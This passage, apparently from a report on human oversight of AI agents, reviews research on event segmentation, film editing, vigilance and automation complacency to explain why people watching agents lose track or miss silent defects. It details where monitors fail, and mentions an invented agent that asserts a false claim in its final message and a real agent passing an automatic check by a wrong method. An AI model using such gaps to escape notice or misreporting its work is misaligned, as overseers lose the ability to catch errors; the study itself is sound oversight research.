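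Experiments that edit the film support the same conclusion. People remember a film cut down to its event boundaries about as well as the whole film. Commercial breaks improve memory when placed at boundaries but impair it when placed elsewhere. The first finding is relevant to summaries and the second to pauses.

### What triggers a boundary

People may mark a boundary in response to prediction error, but they may also mark one when they become uncertain about what comes next, when the context changes, or when they infer that someone has achieved a goal. These triggers often coincide, but in the invented trace they would tend to produce boundaries in somewhat different places.

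| Proposed trigger | Likely boundaries in the invented trace |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | Steps 11, 14 and 21, where tests fail after an apparent repair |
| Uncertainty | After step 13, when the agent could stop, tidy up or run more tests |
| Change of context | Step 10, where reading gives way to editing, and step 15, where the agent turns to the weekly report |
| Achieved goal | After step 9, when the agent seems to have found the cause, and after steps 13 and 23, when tests pass |

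Uncertainty differs from prediction error because it comes before the event. A driver approaching an unfamiliar junction knows the next turn is hard to predict before making any wrong prediction. Kosie and Baldwin think uncertainty explains why people pay more attention at boundaries. They showed people slideshows of activities such as polishing boots, with every second picture removed for some viewers. Those viewers spent longer on each remaining picture, but the pattern of longer and shorter looks barely changed, even where a boundary picture was missing. People seem to follow how predictable the activity is without needing to see the exact moment of change.

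Güler and colleagues support the role of context with four experiments that tried to separate the effect of a change in context from the effect of surprise. People judged a series of pictures by one rule, such as whether they liked the object or whether it was bigger than a shoebox. In the first experiment, a single picture with a different rule and reward interrupted the series after every few pictures. People remembered the order of two pictures 68% of the time when no interruption came between them and 64% of the time when one did, which is weak evidence of a boundary. In the second experiment, the new rule and reward lasted for six pictures, and the difference was larger, at 70% against 58%.

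In the fourth experiment, a counter showed people when the next change would come, so the change should have caused little surprise. Memory for order was 68% within events and 56% across them, almost the same as the 67% and 56% without a counter. In the third experiment, however, interruptions alone also reduced memory for order, from 64% to 57%, so surprise may still have some effect. The experiments measured memory for lists of pictures, not the boundaries people perceive while watching someone pursue a goal.

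Goals affect how people divide purposeful activity into events. In one study that Zacks and colleagues discuss, people watched an activity in which a tone sounded, then tried to mark when they had heard it. They were accurate if the tone had sounded when the actor completed a goal. If it had sounded midway, they remembered it as closer to the completion than it was. Infants of 10 to 11 months also looked longer at a film that paused in the middle of an action than at one that paused after it. In event segmentation theory, goals affect segmentation through prediction. People use an inferred goal to predict what will happen, and those predictions fail once the goal is complete.

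A visible change alone is not enough for a boundary, since film viewers often fail to notice cuts.

### Computer models of segmentation

Researchers test these accounts by building programs that divide activity and comparing the programs' boundaries with people's. Reynolds, Zacks and Braver (2007) trained a neural network to predict the movements of 18 points on an actor's body. Its errors were larger when one action ended and another began, and it predicted better when it used those errors to update its model of the current event. This showed that the mechanism in event segmentation theory can work. But the researchers had joined separate actions, which made the transitions abrupt, and the network divided activity at only one level.

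Franklin and colleagues (2020) built a more general model that learns different kinds of event and infers which one is under way. It places a boundary when the inferred kind changes. They used natural films and compared the model's boundaries with people's. Earlier work had not done this, according to Basgol, Ayhan and Ugur (2022) in *Predictive Event Segmentation and Representation with Neural Networks*.

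Basgol and colleagues' program has several small networks that each learn to predict one kind of event. A controller switches between them when prediction error becomes too high, and changing its sensitivity produces finer or coarser units. At both levels, the program's boundaries correlated with people's more strongly than the boundaries from Franklin and colleagues' model did. That comparison is not quite fair, because the films used to test Basgol and colleagues' program were much simpler, showing only points of light on an actor's joints.

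Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues (2026) tested error against uncertainty most directly, in *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*. They compared two models on four films of everyday activities. One model re-evaluated which event was happening when the scene differed too much from its prediction, and the other when its prediction was too uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the prediction 32 times, each with random parts of the network switched off, and calculating how much the results varied.

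The prediction-error and uncertainty models each helped predict where people placed boundaries, even after the researchers controlled for the other, and uncertainty was the stronger predictor. Together the models explained about 20% of the variation in people's boundaries. This is more than half of what any model could explain, because people's boundaries have a reliability of only about 0.6, which limits the explainable variation to 0.6², or 36%.

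Nguyen and colleagues also found that the two kinds of boundary were associated with changes in partly different brain regions and at different times. They suggest that several triggers may each update a different part of the event model. Other mechanisms, such as uncertainty about which hidden cause is producing what people see, could help explain the remaining 16 percentage points. Prediction error therefore looks like one important trigger among several. This changes what someone monitoring an agent needs, because they can become uncertain and start paying attention before an unexpected step, but can be surprised only after it.

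### How knowledge and surprise change the size of units

In 1973, Newtson inserted one unexpected action into a predictable film and found that people then divided the activity into smaller units. He thought people use the largest units they can while the activity makes sense, and switch to smaller ones when it doesn't. Zacks and colleagues argue instead that people always divide activity at several levels at once. In their account, long-range predictions keep failing when the activity becomes confusing, so people lose the larger units and keep only the smaller ones. On either account, someone monitoring a run with many unexpected failures may still understand each step but lose track of how the steps fit together.

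What people believe an activity shows can also affect how they divide it into units. In the study of animated maps, one group saw the maps framed in terms of days and the other in terms of years. Units averaged 4.6 seconds in the "days" group and 5.7 seconds in the "years" group, a small difference compared with the standard deviation in unit length of about six seconds.

In Zacks and Tversky's experiment, familiarity with an activity seems to have helped people see how small actions form larger ones, without changing the size of the units they used. The experiment included two familiar activities (making a bed and washing dishes) and two unfamiliar ones (assembling a saxophone and fertilising houseplants). People marked about as many boundaries in both kinds, but their fine and coarse boundaries lined up better in the familiar ones. The similar number of boundaries is surprising, because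 experts can predict further ahead and so might be expected to use larger units. Zacks and colleagues give the example of baseball fans, who know why all the players suddenly run off the field at the end of an inning.

A short lesson may not be enough for this benefit. In *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity* (2023), researchers taught older adults about an unfamiliar activity before they watched it. The lesson improved their recognition memory but not their segmentation or their memory for order. If the same holds for people monitoring AI agents, a brief explanation of an agent's task might help them remember what they saw without helping them see its structure.

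### A monitor who does not know the agent's plan

None of these experiments used an agent's trace, so their implications for monitors are inferences. A monitor who doesn't know the plan can still see what kind of action the agent takes at each step. If they marked a boundary in the invented trace whenever the kind of action changed, for example from a search to a read, they would have 18 units instead of nine. If people divide unfamiliar traces the way they divide the assembly of a saxophone, the number of units may not rise, but the monitor will have more trouble grouping them. In both cases, the monitor could list recent actions correctly without knowing what they were for, which is one way of losing track.

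Knowing the plan should therefore make a run easier to follow. If the monitor knows at step 16 that the agent intends to convert every use of order times to UTC, they will expect edits to report.py, weekly.py and export.py, and can treat the four edits in steps 17 to 20 as one event.

The same knowledge may not help people detect errors, and could even make it harder. A plan to label order times as UTC contains the mistake, so a monitor who accepts the plan will find step 10 entirely predictable. Step 9 would surprise them only if they knew that the shop's checkout code writes Berlin time. Prediction error depends on what the observer expects, so a silent defect produces none in someone who shares the agent's false belief. Knowing the agent's plan should mainly help people follow a run, while knowing the shop's software should mainly help them notice errors.

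Very fast agents could make this kind of grouping harder, as well as reading. At 750 tokens per second, a model would write 24 steps of median length in about seven seconds, not counting tool time. The nine fine units in the table would then last less than a second each, while the briefest event models in Zacks and colleagues' theory cover a few seconds. Someone watching live might therefore perceive the whole repair as one event, "the agent fixed the tests", and have to divide it into parts afterwards.

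A monitor who has only watched a long run may follow each minute of it and still be unable to say how its main parts fit together. A 40-minute computer-use task is long enough to contain one or two units of the size that Cutting and Armstrong's students found in films, but those students had a written list of scenes and several days to think.

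## What film editing shows about following broken-up action

An agent's work is usually more broken up than the household tasks in most event-segmentation experiments. In the invented repair of the sales report, 22 of the 23 moves between steps lead to a different file or tool. Feature films are fragmented too, yet most people follow them with little effort. A film is a series of shots, each a continuous view from one camera. A cut is the abrupt change from one shot to the next, and a scene is made up of several shots of the same continuing action. If people can follow a story through thousands of cuts, the jumps in a trace may matter less than one would expect. But film viewers may also have help that readers of traces lack.

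### Why viewers overlook cuts

Over more than a century, film-makers have learned how to cut without confusing people, using conventions called continuity editing. *Sequences in popular cinema generate inconsistent event segmentation* (Cutting, 2019) describes the main ones. A scene opens with a wide view that shows where everyone is, and the camera then moves closer. In a conversation, the camera stays on one side of an imaginary line between the speakers, so the person on the left of the screen stays on the left. When a character looks at something off the screen, the next shot shows what they see. When a character starts to sit down in one shot, they finish sitting down in the next. Editors also prepare viewers for a change of scene, for example by ending one scene with information that explains the move to the next.

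Editors have long assumed that viewers don't notice most of these cuts. Smith and Henderson (2008) tested this in *Edit Blindness* by asking seven people to watch five-minute excerpts from seven feature films and press a button whenever they saw an edit. An eye tracker recorded where the viewers looked. The viewers missed 15.8% of all edits. The researchers then compared 117 cuts that led to similar views of people.

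| Type of cut | What continues across the cut | Cuts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Between scenes | Nothing | 9.4% |
| Between people looking towards each other | The scene and the line of sight | 10.9% |
| Within a scene | The scene | 25.1% |
| In the middle of a movement | The scene and the movement | 32.4% |

Viewers missed cuts within a scene reliably more often than cuts between scenes, although the experiment was small and had only 15 cuts in the middle of a movement. The miss rates are high given that the viewers' only task was to look for cuts. Someone watching a film for pleasure probably notices fewer.

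The eye recordings gave little support to some editors' belief that a good cut goes unnoticed because it coincides with a blink or an eye movement. Viewers' eyes were less likely to be moving when they missed a cut in the middle of an on-screen movement than when they noticed one. Smith and Henderson think most missed cuts are due to inattention, because people can't help following the story and so have less attention left for the editing. *An exploration of the editing cut as an articulator in film* summarises Smith's later theory that continuity editing relies on cues that guide attention in everyday life, such as movement, another person's gaze or a turn in conversation. A viewer who follows these cues is already interested in what the next shot will show.

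Instructions can greatly affect what people notice. In a 1997 experiment that Smith and Henderson describe, 66% of viewers failed to notice a change to the main actor across a cut. Fewer than 5% missed it when they knew to look for such a change. Nobody can give a human monitor an equally precise instruction, because nobody knows in advance which step of a run will be wrong.

A reader could overlook one jump in the invented trace in much the same way. Between steps 8 and 9, the agent moves from models.py to settings.py. A reader following the search for the missing time zone would see settings.py as the next place to look, and may not notice that the trace has moved from the shop's orders to its log files.

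### Shots have become shorter

Viewers of popular films now see far more cuts than audiences did in the mid-twentieth century. In *Quicker, Faster, Darker*, Cutting, Brunick and colleagues (2011) measured 160 English-language films released between 1935 and 2010 and found that shots had become shorter. According to *Temporal fractals in movies and mind*, the mean shot lasted about ten seconds in 1950 and about four in 2010. Scenes also became shorter, from about 90 seconds in 1940 to about 50 in 2010.

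At those lengths, a scene in 2010 had about 12 shots, which fits Cutting's estimate that only about 10% of cuts in popular films are scene boundaries. Viewers therefore get a new view about every four seconds but have to work out a new situation only about once a minute.

By this measure, many coding agents are not especially fast. Claude Code's model takes a median of 7.2 seconds to write a step, so its jumps between files come more slowly than the cuts in a recent film. At 750 tokens per second, a step of median length would take about 0.3 seconds, far faster than ordinary editing. However, average shot lengths show what audiences are used to, not the speed at which they would lose track.

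A new shot also contains less new information than a new step. A shot usually shows people and a room the viewer has already seen, whereas a typical Claude Code step adds text that would take three minutes to read. Films also give their audience time to settle in. *The evolution of pace in popular movies* reports that the typical film of the last 70 years opens with relatively long, wide shots. By contrast, an agent starts reading files at full speed, when the person monitoring it knows least about the task.

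### Which breaks start a new event

*The impact of continuity editing in narrative film on event segmentation* (Magliano and Zacks, 2011) compared three types of cut in the 1956 French film *The Red Balloon*. Some cuts continued the same action in the same place and time. Others jumped in place or time while the action went on, as when a character keeps walking but is suddenly in another street. The third type also broke off the action. According to *Movie editing influences spectators' time perception* (Kovarski, Dos Reis and colleagues, 2022), breaks in the action were a more reliable predictor than jumps in place or time alone of when viewers would perceive a new event. Magliano and Zacks concluded that commercial editing helps people understand events that continue across jumps in place and time.

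In a trace, a change of file is like a change of place in a film, and a change in what the agent is trying to do is like a break in the action. The edits to four files in steps 17 to 20 can therefore count as one event. Steps 13 and 14 both run tests, so nothing on the screen suggests a new event, but one begins at step 14, when the agent has finished checking its first repair and starts to look for other failures. A display that marked a new event at every change of file or tool would mark 22 events in this run and still miss the one at step 14.

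Cuts that only change the camera angle may not make viewers perceive a new event. For *Do film cuts facilitate the perceptual and cognitive organization of activity sequences?*, Schwan, Garsoffky and Hesse (2000) filmed two activities of about 15 minutes, upgrading a computer and cleaning a police pistol. Computer experts and police officers first marked where each part of the work ended. The researchers then edited two versions of each film, one with 32 to 34 cuts at boundaries the experts agreed on and one with 32 cuts at moments no expert had marked.

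Forty students who did not know these activities each watched one version and pressed a button to mark the end of each work step. They pressed in about 25% of the two-second intervals at the experts' boundaries and in 4% of those where no expert had seen one. The position of the cuts made no reliable difference. An earlier experiment found more button presses just after cuts in commercial training videos, but professional editors probably place their cuts at boundaries anyway.

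The cuts had a small effect on memory. The students remembered about the same amount from either version, but they recalled more separate actions around a boundary when a cut accompanied it. Badly placed cuts may have confused some of them. Among students who saw cuts away from the boundaries, those who marked more steps remembered less of the film, with a correlation of −0.66. The other group showed no clear relationship. Each group had only 20 students, so this is weak evidence of harm.

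If traces work like these films, a display that switches from the terminal to the browser when a subtask ends should help the monitor remember that subtask. Switching in the middle of a subtask might do little harm if the monitor can see that the same work is continuing. The students could always see this because every shot showed the same man sitting at the same table.

A cut may also make images harder to remember. Kovarski and colleagues showed 90 people clips of about three seconds from *The Red Balloon* and later gave them an unannounced memory test on still images. People correctly recognised 74% of images from clips without a cut, 68% from clips where the action continued across a cut, and 62% from clips where it did not. In a second experiment with 60 people, the figures were 74%, 71% and 69%, and no two of them differed reliably. Any loss is therefore probably small, at least for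 very short clips.

### Passages that viewers divide differently

Viewers don't always agree on whether a change of place, time or character starts a new event. Cutting analysed how people divided 24 popular films from 1940 to 2010 into events, with three viewers judging each film. The viewers marked a new event at 85% of such changes between ordinary scenes, but at only 44% of changes inside sequences. A sequence here is a run of short, scene-like pieces that the soundtrack holds together, such as a chase that keeps switching between the hunter and the hunted. In montages, where each shot may jump to another place or year, viewers marked only 15% of the changes.

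Sequences have the same types of change as the rest of the film, so something else must make the boundaries less clear. Viewers were less consistent when shots were short, when the camera was close and when music was playing. Together, these factors explained 26% of the variation in their judgements. The analysis is correlational, but continuous music and a steady rhythm probably encourage people to treat the pieces as one event.

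Agents produce similar passages when they alternate between editing and testing, or between a web page and a spreadsheet. One monitor might describe ten minutes of this as a single event and another as a dozen, and both could be following the run correctly. Researchers measuring how well people follow a trace should not treat every disagreement about where events begin and end as a sign that someone has lost track. The problem is greater when the alternating pieces come from different agents, because the pieces may be unrelated.

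### When part of the action is missing

Editors routinely leave out parts of an action, and viewers rarely notice short gaps. *Perceptual oddities* describes an experiment by Levin and colleagues in which viewers judged whether the action continued smoothly across cuts. Skipping or repeating 400 milliseconds of the action did not affect their judgements unless they were told to examine the edits closely.

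The position of a gap matters as well as its length. In 1976, Newtson and Engquist deleted short pieces of film and asked viewers to detect the deletions. Kosie and Baldwin report that viewers detected them faster at event boundaries than in the middle of an event. Newtson and Engquist also showed people series of still images from a film. According to Hard and colleagues, people described the images more accurately and put them in order better when the images came from event boundaries than when they came from between boundaries. In a later experiment, people who saw only the material between boundaries remembered much less than people who saw the whole film.

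This appears to conflict with Kosie and Baldwin's own slideshow experiment, where removing every other picture barely changed people's pattern of attention. For pictures that appeared in both the full and reduced versions, viewing times had a correlation of 0.72. Viewers later recalled 50% of the actions from the full slideshows and 44% from the reduced ones, a difference too small to be reliable. But the remaining pictures were never more than a second apart. People may struggle without boundaries only when all the material around them is missing too.

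These viewers also set their own pace, and those who looked longer remembered more. Someone reviewing a finished run can make up for gaps by looking longer, but someone watching live can't slow the agent down. The activities were also familiar, such as making coffee, where it is easy to guess what happens between two pictures.

The gaps in a trace are often much larger. Hiding a step may remove a whole file or several pages of output, and the reader can guess what was there only if they know how such work usually goes. Even if they guess correctly what the agent did, they may not know what it found. Suppose the display left out step 7 of the invented trace, the search for the origin of order times. The reader would still see the agent read models.py and settings.py and then start its repair, which makes sense, but they wouldn't see that the search had also found checkout.py, the file that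 shows the repair is wrong. Film research measures whether people understand and remember the action despite a gap, and neither ability would help this reader detect the error.

### Joining halfway

People monitoring an agent often start watching in the middle of a run, because they were doing something else or the agent has stopped to ask for approval. Loschky, Larson and colleagues (2015), in *What Would Jaws Do?*, studied the equivalent situation in film with a 12-second clip from the James Bond film *Moonraker*. A villain called Jaws is falling after his parachute fails to open, and the film cuts back and forth between him and a circus tent. Half of the 98 participants saw only this clip, and the other half first saw the preceding three minutes. After each shot, participants typed what they thought was happening.

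Of the 49 people who had seen the earlier part, 40 wrote that Jaws would land on the tent, compared with 24 of the 49 latecomers. However, 40 latecomers mentioned that there was a tent, compared with 26 people in the other group. The latecomers described what was on the screen but less often understood why it was there.

A second experiment with 88 people suggests that latecomers also saw less connection between the shots. When the tent first appeared, 17 latecomers marked a new event, compared with 7 people who had seen the earlier part. When it appeared again, 27 latecomers and 12 of the others did so. Both groups saw the same cuts, so whether viewers saw a cut as the start of a new event depended partly on what they already knew.

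In a third experiment, Loschky and colleagues recorded people's eye movements and asked at the end what would happen next. This time, 91% of people with context and 71% of latecomers predicted the landing, yet both groups had looked at nearly the same places. By their measure, the film influenced gaze at least six times as strongly as context did. The groups' gaze differed most clearly when the tent first appeared, with latecomers looking around the screen more. Eye tracking can show that someone monitoring an agent looked at the right line of its trace, but it would be poor evidence that they understood it.

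A monitor who joined the invented run at step 17 would be in a similar position. They could correctly report that the agent was editing dates.py, report.py, weekly.py and export.py, but they might see four separate changes instead of one repair. They could probably work out the connection after a few steps, just as many latecomers understood the clip within 12 seconds. The false assumption would be harder to spot, because by then the code treats order times as UTC, and the agent gave its reason at step 9, before the monitor joined.

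*Perceptual oddities* also notes that people become better at interpreting films as they see more of them. In 2010, Schwan and Ildirar showed film clips to adults in southern Turkey who had seen few or no films. These viewers misunderstood some common types of cut, but did better when a familiar activity connected the shots. If this applies to traces, a programmer who has never used an agent may still follow its jumps, because finding a fault, changing the code and running the tests is a familiar routine. Someone with no programming experience would have to learn the display and the work at the same time.

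### Where the comparison with film breaks down

All of these experiments used films, slideshows or still images, so applying their results to agent traces is an inference. None of the trace experiments described earlier tested whether jumps are easier to follow at event boundaries. Schwan and colleagues' design would suit such a test, because a display could show the same run with changes of view at the ends of subtasks or in the middle of them.

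The largest difference between a film and an agent's trace is that a film's editor knows how the story ends. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Naturalistic Movie Neuroimaging Through Film Form* that directors and editors largely control what viewers attend to, whereas people in everyday life explore their surroundings for themselves. In the *Moonraker* clip, viewers' eyes scattered briefly after each cut, then moved within about a third of a second to the centre of the screen, where the film-makers had usually put the important object. In a trace, the important line may be anywhere in a long file, and nothing ensures that two readers will look at the same part.

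A trace also doesn't highlight important details. At step 7, checkout.py is one of two names in a list of search results. An editor who knew about the mistake would have given that name a close-up. The agent could produce an edited version of its run afterwards, but it still wrote in its final message that order times are in UTC, so its version would probably leave out checkout.py too.

Film viewers can recognise a familiar room at a glance, but two source files look much alike until someone reads them, so a reader has to notice the file name to know that an agent's trace has moved. But a reader can also stop, scroll back and compare two distant steps, which a cinema audience can't do. The experiments on cuts therefore apply best to live watching, especially of browser agents, and less well to reviewing a finished log.

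Film viewers also have no reason to check the story. When a character leaves one building and enters another, they assume the character travelled between them, and continuity editing encourages them not to think about it. A monitor sometimes has to question such a gap, such as how the agent got from a setting for log files to a conclusion about customers' orders. Smoothing this jump, perhaps with a caption that reads "The agent finds the time zone and begins the repair", would help people follow the run but make them less likely to stop at the one place where they could have caught the mistake.

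## Why people who watch one agent still miss its errors

Decades before AI agents existed, researchers began studying why people miss things on screens they are watching. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory test, people watched a hand move in regular steps around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double jump, when the hand moved twice the usual distance. They could easily keep up with the hand but still missed many of the double jumps.

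### Attention during a long watch

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare but important signals, and psychologists call its decline over time the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's test, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces this pattern through later research.

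*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance in Mackworth's experiments. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also helped considerably.

Researchers still disagree about whether sensitivity falls, the criterion becomes stricter or attention lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues find the best recent support for stricter criteria and lapses of attention. Some early researchers thought that sensitivity falls more when items arrive quickly, which would matter for very fast agents, but Klein and Feltmate note that later work has challenged this.

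The vigilance decrement probably has little effect on people watching most coding requests, because the requests are short. Writing the next prompt also interrupts the watch, much as the telephone call did in Mackworth's experiment. The decrement matters more when a computer-use task runs for 40 minutes without a break.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss a signal when signals are rare, even at the start of a watch. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and reported when one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were common, people detected more of them but also made more false reports, so rarity had made them less willing to report a signal.

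This can be a sensible response. If a monitor wants to be right as often as possible, and a proportion *p* of runs is faulty, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Reviewer A in the earlier invented example had a d′ of 1.68 and rejected 80% of faulty runs when half of all runs were faulty. If only 5% were faulty, the best criterion would rise from 0 to 1.75, and Reviewer A would reject just 18% of the faulty runs. Reviewer A would then be right 95.4% of the time, barely better than the 95% from approving everything.

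The formula gives equal weight to a missed fault and a needless rejection. When an agent can delete customer data, a missed fault is far worse, so the monitor should be much quicker to object. But a monitor who rarely sees a fault gets little practice at recognising one and is often wrong when they object.

### Complacency towards reliable machines

People also watch a machine less carefully once they have settled on how much to trust it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four half-hour sessions in a flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the instruments for malfunctions. The program missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

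For some people the program's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose program had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than the others.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail from an earlier version of the experiment with 24 people. The instruments malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes, and the program caught 14 of these at its high setting and nine at its low one. After 40 minutes, people whose program's setting varied were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. The rate stayed low for people whose setting was constant, whether high or low. When the program stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, this group improved but never caught up with the others.

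People in these experiments became complacent only when they had other work to do. In the 1993 research, people who only had to watch the instruments detected failures very well, however reliable the program was. That seems to conflict with Mackworth's result, but his double jumps lasted only a moment, while a malfunction could stay on the screen for ten seconds.

Someone who answers email while an agent works is in a similar position to the people in the flight simulation. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment with coding agents. One recalled checking the system's work carefully at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

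### Taking over after only watching

People who have been watching a machine may be slow to act when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports a study in which a program made decisions for people doing a navigation task. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from working actively to taking in information passively. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

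Research on automated cars gives an idea of the delay. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers need about 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it completely. In 15 seconds, Claude Code's model would write about two steps of typical length. A model running at 750 tokens per second could write about 50 steps in that time, not counting the time its tools take to run.

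Unlike a car on a motorway, a coding agent can usually stop safely while the person works out what is going on, but correcting it is harder. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found correcting an agent mid-run inefficient and unreliable. One preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The evidence for this problem is also somewhat inconsistent. In another 1992 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people did a task by hand for ten minutes, watched a program do it for ten, and then took over again. They showed no lasting loss of performance. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports "somewhat mixed results" from the few systematic studies of how the degree of automation affects people.

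### An experiment with silent defects

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to real work with an agent. Its 36 participants asked a coding agent to write short Python functions for jobs such as billing and attendance lists. Each person received two correct programs, two with silent defects and two with visible failures. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. Each program had to pass a supplied set of checks before they handed it in, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

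When a program failed visibly, a comment beside the failed checks exposed the fault, and people readily identified it. Silent defects were much harder for people, who recognised about 32 (45%) of the 71 with a usable result and resolved 28 (39%).

| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| The person made only general checks, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
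| The person tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |
| The person resolved the defect | 28 |

Most people did some checking of their own, but their checks often could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and the program would report the full charge.

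People who resolved defects usually ran a targeted test of this kind. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capitalization, tested that and saw the program fail. Others left the checking to the agent, for example by asking it to handle unusual cases or write tests, without necessarily knowing what those tests covered.

People also spent more of their time not typing when working on defects they resolved (62%) than on those they missed (43%). They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses. Measures of eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish resolved defects from missed ones.

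More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects, but people with more experience of agents did no better. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

The type of defect mattered even more. People resolved 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of the defects in a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Their average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both tasks. The overall rate of 39% depends on the six defects the researchers chose, so it is not a general estimate of how well people monitor agents.

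Performance improved from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second. Between the rounds, people learned how their first three programs had done. They were no more likely to make extra checks afterwards, but they recognised more of the defects. This fits Mackworth's finding that feedback helps, although practice could also explain the improvement.

People resolved about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round, although some participants said that seeing a failure had made them more careful. The timing may have made a difference. People resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct program came in between.

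This suggests that a failure makes people more cautious only briefly, but the evidence is weak. The first figure comes from only 12 people and the second from six. The researchers' main test, which accounts for several results coming from the same person, gave a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual limit of 0.05. If people had resolved two of the 11 defects instead of one, a simple test that treats every task as independent would give a p-value of about 0.14. However, the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They call the result suggestive, and it would be unwise to use it to estimate how long the added caution lasts.

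### What people do while an agent works

Outside the laboratory, many people don't try to watch. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did generally skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long.

One developer said that critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast" and had switched to writing detailed specifications in advance. Others took the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. Some trusted the agent when they did not know a programming library well enough to judge the work. Some developers did check closely, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know how the code worked.

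A smaller experiment shows how attention can fade within a single task. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four software engineers at one company as they used the coding agent Cline to write a program that copied data between spreadsheets. All four concentrated while they planned the task. Once the agent started work, two looked away from the laptop until the agent produced results or asked a question. A third said "I'm not reading all of that" in response to the output.

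After the experiment, none of the four participants could say how many functions the program had, and only two could explain the first one. All of them had judged the work mainly by whether it produced the right spreadsheet. One noticed that the spreadsheet was wrong and had the agent correct it. With four people and no comparison group, the experiment can't show how common this behaviour is. A competent reviewer might also reasonably ignore the number of functions.

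The biology team that Passi and Singh (2026) observed for *The Oversight Fallacy* gave agents routine laboratory tasks and examined the results and records afterwards. The team did not watch its agents continuously either, even though scientists need to know how an agent reached its result.

### When skipping live watching makes sense

These developers can reasonably argue that watching the run wastes time if the agent takes a minute to do a task and a good test takes a few seconds. They can easily discard a bad result, and the test may reveal errors they would overlook in a scrolling log. Several of the developers interviewed split large tasks into small pieces partly so they could test each piece separately.

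This defence works only if the test can reveal the error. The checks supplied in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment could not reveal the silent defects, and neither could the 41 tests in the invented sales report repair. People who don't know the subject well may be unable to tell what a test leaves out.

An agent can get an acceptable answer using the wrong method. In one task that Passi and Singh describe, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those values across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the automatic check. The team found the error only when it reviewed the agent's calculation.

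In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. To check quickly whether the agent was using the right data, the lead researcher looked at a graph of the two front legs, which should move alternately when a fly walks. But the graph would look right even if the agent had attached every label to the wrong video frame, which happens when an agent overlooks that one programming language counts frames from zero and another from one.

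Testing an agent's work afterwards is too late if the agent has already sent money or deleted the only copy of a file. To prevent such errors, the person needs to limit what the agent can do or require approval before it acts. If an early mistake spoils an hour of work, a person who finds it only at the end has lost much more time than they would have on a one-minute task.

Watching live might not have caught the errors. A biologist watching the fruit-fly analysis would have needed to notice that the program never calculated an average for each fly. They could have found this just as well by briefly checking the right part of the code afterwards.

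### How much of the problem is speed

Speed helps explain why people stop watching. Catalan and colleagues suggest that Cline produced text faster than the engineers could reasonably process it, though they did not test a slower version. Speed also leaves people less time to intervene before an action takes effect and lets agents produce more work than people have time to check thoroughly.

The agent's speed explains much less about the silent defects, because a slower agent would not have shown people which test to run. Participants in that experiment worked on short programs and decided for themselves when they had finished, yet in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve a defect, they never produced evidence that could have revealed it.

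Low motivation probably explains some of these cases. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks seemed low-stakes and did not deserve more effort. The six cases in which people relied entirely on the supplied checks fit this explanation best. The 23 cases with only general checks are harder to interpret, because someone who reruns an example may be saving effort or may not know what else to try.

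Two thirds of the programs in the experiment had a fault, so rarity can't explain these results. If real agents make errors much less often, as they may, people would probably catch a smaller share of them than they did here. Greater consequences could make people more careful and help them catch more.

In the invented repair of the sales report, too, the right test matters more than the agent's speed. However fast the agent had worked, a person who placed a test order at 23:30 and checked which day's report it appeared in would find the mistake.

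## Following several agents at once

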